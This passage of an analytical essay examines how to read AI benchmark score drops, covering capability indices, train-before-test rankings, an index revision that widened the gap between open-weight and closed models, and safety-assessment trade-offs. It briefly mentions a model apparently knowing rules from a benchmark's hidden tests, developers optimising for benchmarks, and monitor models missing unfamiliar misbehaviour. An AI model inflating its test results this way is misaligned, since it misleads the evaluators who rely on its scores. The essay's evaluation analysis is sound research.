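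Under the formula, a large drop can leave the capability estimate unchanged. Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 130 and the successor 155, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the first and 38% on the second, so a 50-point drop between those scores would leave the estimate at 150. If the model instead scored 20% on the successor, that result alone would imply a capability of about 141, and the combined estimate would fall between 141 and 150.

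Scores can also differ between tests of equal difficulty. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, a drop of 14 points. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%, a rise of 13 points.

A reader can also use this scale to estimate how much one inflated score matters. Suppose a model should score 60% on a benchmark but scores 73%. An estimate of its capability from that benchmark alone would be about 3 points too high if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, or 7 if it had WeirdML's. Averaging that estimate equally with nine accurate ones would reduce the error to less than one point, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This is only a rough guide, because the fit doesn't weight benchmarks exactly equally. A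 single inflated score also matters more when a model has few scores, and Epoch AI requires only four between 10% and 90%.

The index can't detect score inflation that all models share on one benchmark. If every model had memorised part of a test, the fit would treat that test as easier. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, making their models appear more capable than they are.

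The first scores on a successor benchmark are a poor guide to how much more capability models need to solve it. When nearly all models score close to zero, a very hard test and an extremely hard one produce almost the same data. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any existing measure has this property, since equal steps in what researchers measure need not be equal steps in capability. The objection applies even more strongly to raw percentages, where a 20-point drop from 95% need not reflect the same difference in capability as a 20-point drop from 60%.

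### Equal preparation before the test

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from how well each model has been prepared for each one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models, as released, on 24 benchmarks. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions (1,464 copies in all), and ranked the models again.

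Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better in 87% of cases on average, up from about 76%. MRPC, a paraphrase task from GLUE, had looked like an outlier, but its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.73.

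The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 69% to 85%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. Benchmark rankings also agreed more closely with how well the models predicted ordinary text. Much of the apparent variation in the models' abilities was apparently due to differences in preparation.

When a model falls behind others that matched it on the original benchmark, researchers could train all of them for the successor and compare them again. If the model catches up, it probably lacked preparation for the new task. If it stays behind, a lasting difference in ability is more likely.

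The evidence comes from models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly from multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues also left out several benchmarks on which fine-tuning went wrong, for example because many models failed to improve. Rankings of large agents on long tasks may not agree as closely. Outsiders often can't fine-tune the leading commercial models, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

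### What a common dimension does not prove

Zhang and colleagues leave open what their main component represents. It rises with the computing power used in pretraining, but it could reflect model size, general capability or something else.

The correlations could come from a single underlying ability, which Burnham calls the "deep" world, or from separate abilities that developers improve together, the "contingent" world. The Claude profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally exceptional at mathematics.

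In the deep world, a model with a high index score should do well on an unfamiliar task without special preparation, but in the contingent world it might do badly until its developer trains it for that task. Burnham suggests distinguishing the two by testing models on something unusual that is absent from their training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

A dimension that fits models may also not fit people. Most people find ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy and can't answer graduate-level science questions, while many language models have struggled with the puzzles but been able to answer the science questions. The order of difficulty in an AI capability index therefore applies to the models tested, and placing a human score on the index could be very misleading.

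### The Artificial Analysis revision of October 2026

Revising an index can suddenly lower one group of models relative to another. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12.

The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights, so calling the model open-weight was a forecast. The best models with released weights scored 32, which made their gap with Claude 26 points. The announcement doesn't name the models behind the earlier 3-point figure.

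The published results show where most of the new gap comes from:

| Evaluation | Weight in the index | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

These four evaluations account for at least 11 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0 are new to the index, and the other two replace earlier versions. Artificial Analysis also removed three evaluations. The changed mix of tasks is therefore the most direct explanation, although it could have lowered the score for several reasons.

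The new tasks may separate all models more. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 points apart on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference grew from 20 points to 29. Contamination can't easily explain this, because each pair of scores comes from a single model. If the 3-point gap between open and closed models had grown in the same proportion, it would have become 4 to 6 points. That leaves 6 to 8 points for other causes, unless the new tasks reward long work more than other strengths.

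The selection of questions slightly widens the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi in the index. The physics test CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, leaving out those that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi both solve all the omitted questions, their gap on the full test is 9 points instead of 16, which would reduce their gap in the index by about 0.7 points.

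Closed models might also have a real lead in newer kinds of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark belongs to an era in which a leading company moves ahead with a new method and open-weight developers then learn to copy it. They say an index that adds long agent tasks and scientific work would show a wider gap, because open-weight models have had less time to catch up on those tasks. In that case, open-weight models' scores on older benchmarks might not be inflated at all.

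Finally, the old gap could have been too small because open-weight models had inflated scores on public tests. Artificial Analysis has made such inflation harder by raising the share of private or held-out material in its index from 20% to 40% in version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and to 60% in version 5. But the announced weights imply that HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which contribute almost 7 of the 12 points, are outside the private part. The private or held-out material therefore can't be the main reason for the wider gap.

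Inflation could still have raised Kimi's scores on other tests. Kimi leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, and in earlier experiments it showed signs of knowing rules from that benchmark's hidden tests. In version 5 of the index, ten inflated points on Terminal-Bench would add only one point to Kimi's overall score. The effect on the old index depends on how much weight Terminal-Bench had there.

The wider gap on version 5 is good evidence that open-weight models trail by more on these harder tasks than a reader of version 4.3 would have expected. It is not evidence that they were falling further behind over time, because the models didn't change on the day of the revision. Nor does it mean the lead in general capability is four times as large, because the two versions' points are not the same unit. Even the ranking of the best models depends on the mix of tasks, since six different models lead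 at least one of the nine evaluations.

To test for inflation, researchers could write new items using the procedures of the three removed evaluations and run the same models on them. If the open-weight models kept their old scores, the change of tasks would be the better explanation.

### Chollet's case against reading skill as intelligence

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can increase skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A program built to play chess brilliantly may be unable to learn anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard the generalization was.

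On this view, a successor is most informative when models are first tested on it. If scores fall sharply on a new format and recover after developers train for it, the recovery shows that developers can produce the skill, but not that models have become better at learning. The train-before-test results support part of this argument, since modest preparation changed many rankings. So does a July 2026 finding from Epoch AI that models seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game.

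By Chollet's definition, the best evidence of intelligence would be a model that learns a new kind of task, unknown to its developers in advance, with about as little experience as a person needs. GPT-6 Astra's result on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, two months after Epoch AI's report, meets much of this standard because the scoring rewards efficient play. The remaining doubt is how much Astra practiced on similar games in training. Equally good results on a new format, before any developer could prepare for it, would largely remove that doubt.

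The distinction may matter little in practice. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can include in training. If those tasks cover nearly all valuable work, a model could transform the economy without learning new skills as efficiently as a person. But its weaknesses would then appear in unusual situations, where tests are least useful for predicting failures.

### Bowman's warning against underclaiming

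In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, who helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, warned that researchers were describing language systems as weaker than they were, often in reaction to hype. For example, they cited failures of older systems as if these showed the limits of current ones. He argued that such claims make researchers less credible when they warn about present harms, and leave society less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

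A score drop is a result about particular models and settings, but it is easy to mistake it for a limit of AI in general. The best scores on USAMO proofs rose from below 5% to about 95% within a year, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly due to the harness. These low scores did not justify general claims such as "AI can't write proofs" or "AI can't learn a game."

Bowman's warning still allows for evidence of real limits. A failure should count as such evidence if it occurs in the best current models, under good elicitation, on valid items, and persists when researchers vary the prompts and settings. A claim about the whole approach needs stronger evidence, such as a weakness that remains as models grow and receive relevant training. BERT's errors on HANS would not qualify, because extra training examples removed most of them.

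Chollet and Bowman can both be right, because Chollet is mainly concerned with what high scores fail to prove and Bowman with what low scores fail to prove. Their concerns support different conclusions when a later model closes a gap. The new skill counts in a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, however the developer produced it. But the amount of preparation is crucial to judging how a model will handle something nobody prepared it for.

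### The cost of each mistake

A forecaster who treats a drop as a lasting limit will underestimate future progress. Even forecasts based on many benchmarks can be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, because developers then introduced reasoning models. Forecasters who ignore drops can overestimate progress instead. The prediction that Humanity's Last Exam might be saturated within a year, for example, was too optimistic. They may also expect maintainers to accept a coding model's work because the model scores high on a benchmark.

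In safety assessment, one of the two mistakes can do much more harm than the other. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a company thinks there is a 20% chance its model has a dangerous ability, and the model then scores low on a new test of it. If a capable model would score low 40% of the time because of poor elicitation, and an incapable one 95% of the time, the company's estimate should fall to about 10%. If better elicitation cuts the 40% to 5%, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

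If missing the ability would be 20 times as bad as keeping unnecessary safeguards, the company should keep the safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. So even though both tests gave low scores, the company should keep the safeguards after the poorly elicited test and could drop them after the better-elicited one.

Overestimating a model is also dangerous when people rely on it. A company might let a model monitor other AI systems because it did well on a saturated test, and then find that it misses unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A score drop on a test with a new format is a useful warning in this case, even if the model's general capability is high.

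Assessors can learn more from saturated tests by reading the models' solutions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an experiment in which language models compared pairs of correct solutions to easy items. The comparisons predicted ability on harder items with about one-fifth the squared error of a baseline that assigned every new model the older models' average.

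Judges calibrated on earlier models underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, an error of 2.5 units would mean, for example, predicting a score of 30% for a model that actually scores 84%. Relying on judges calibrated this way could therefore fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when an accurate warning is most valuable.

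These errors do more harm when companies tie decisions to measured capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Measuring it doesn't require a harness and avoids most problems with answer keys, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

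Companies would therefore still need to test the finished model, which is becoming difficult in one of the most important areas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly while getting harder to measure.
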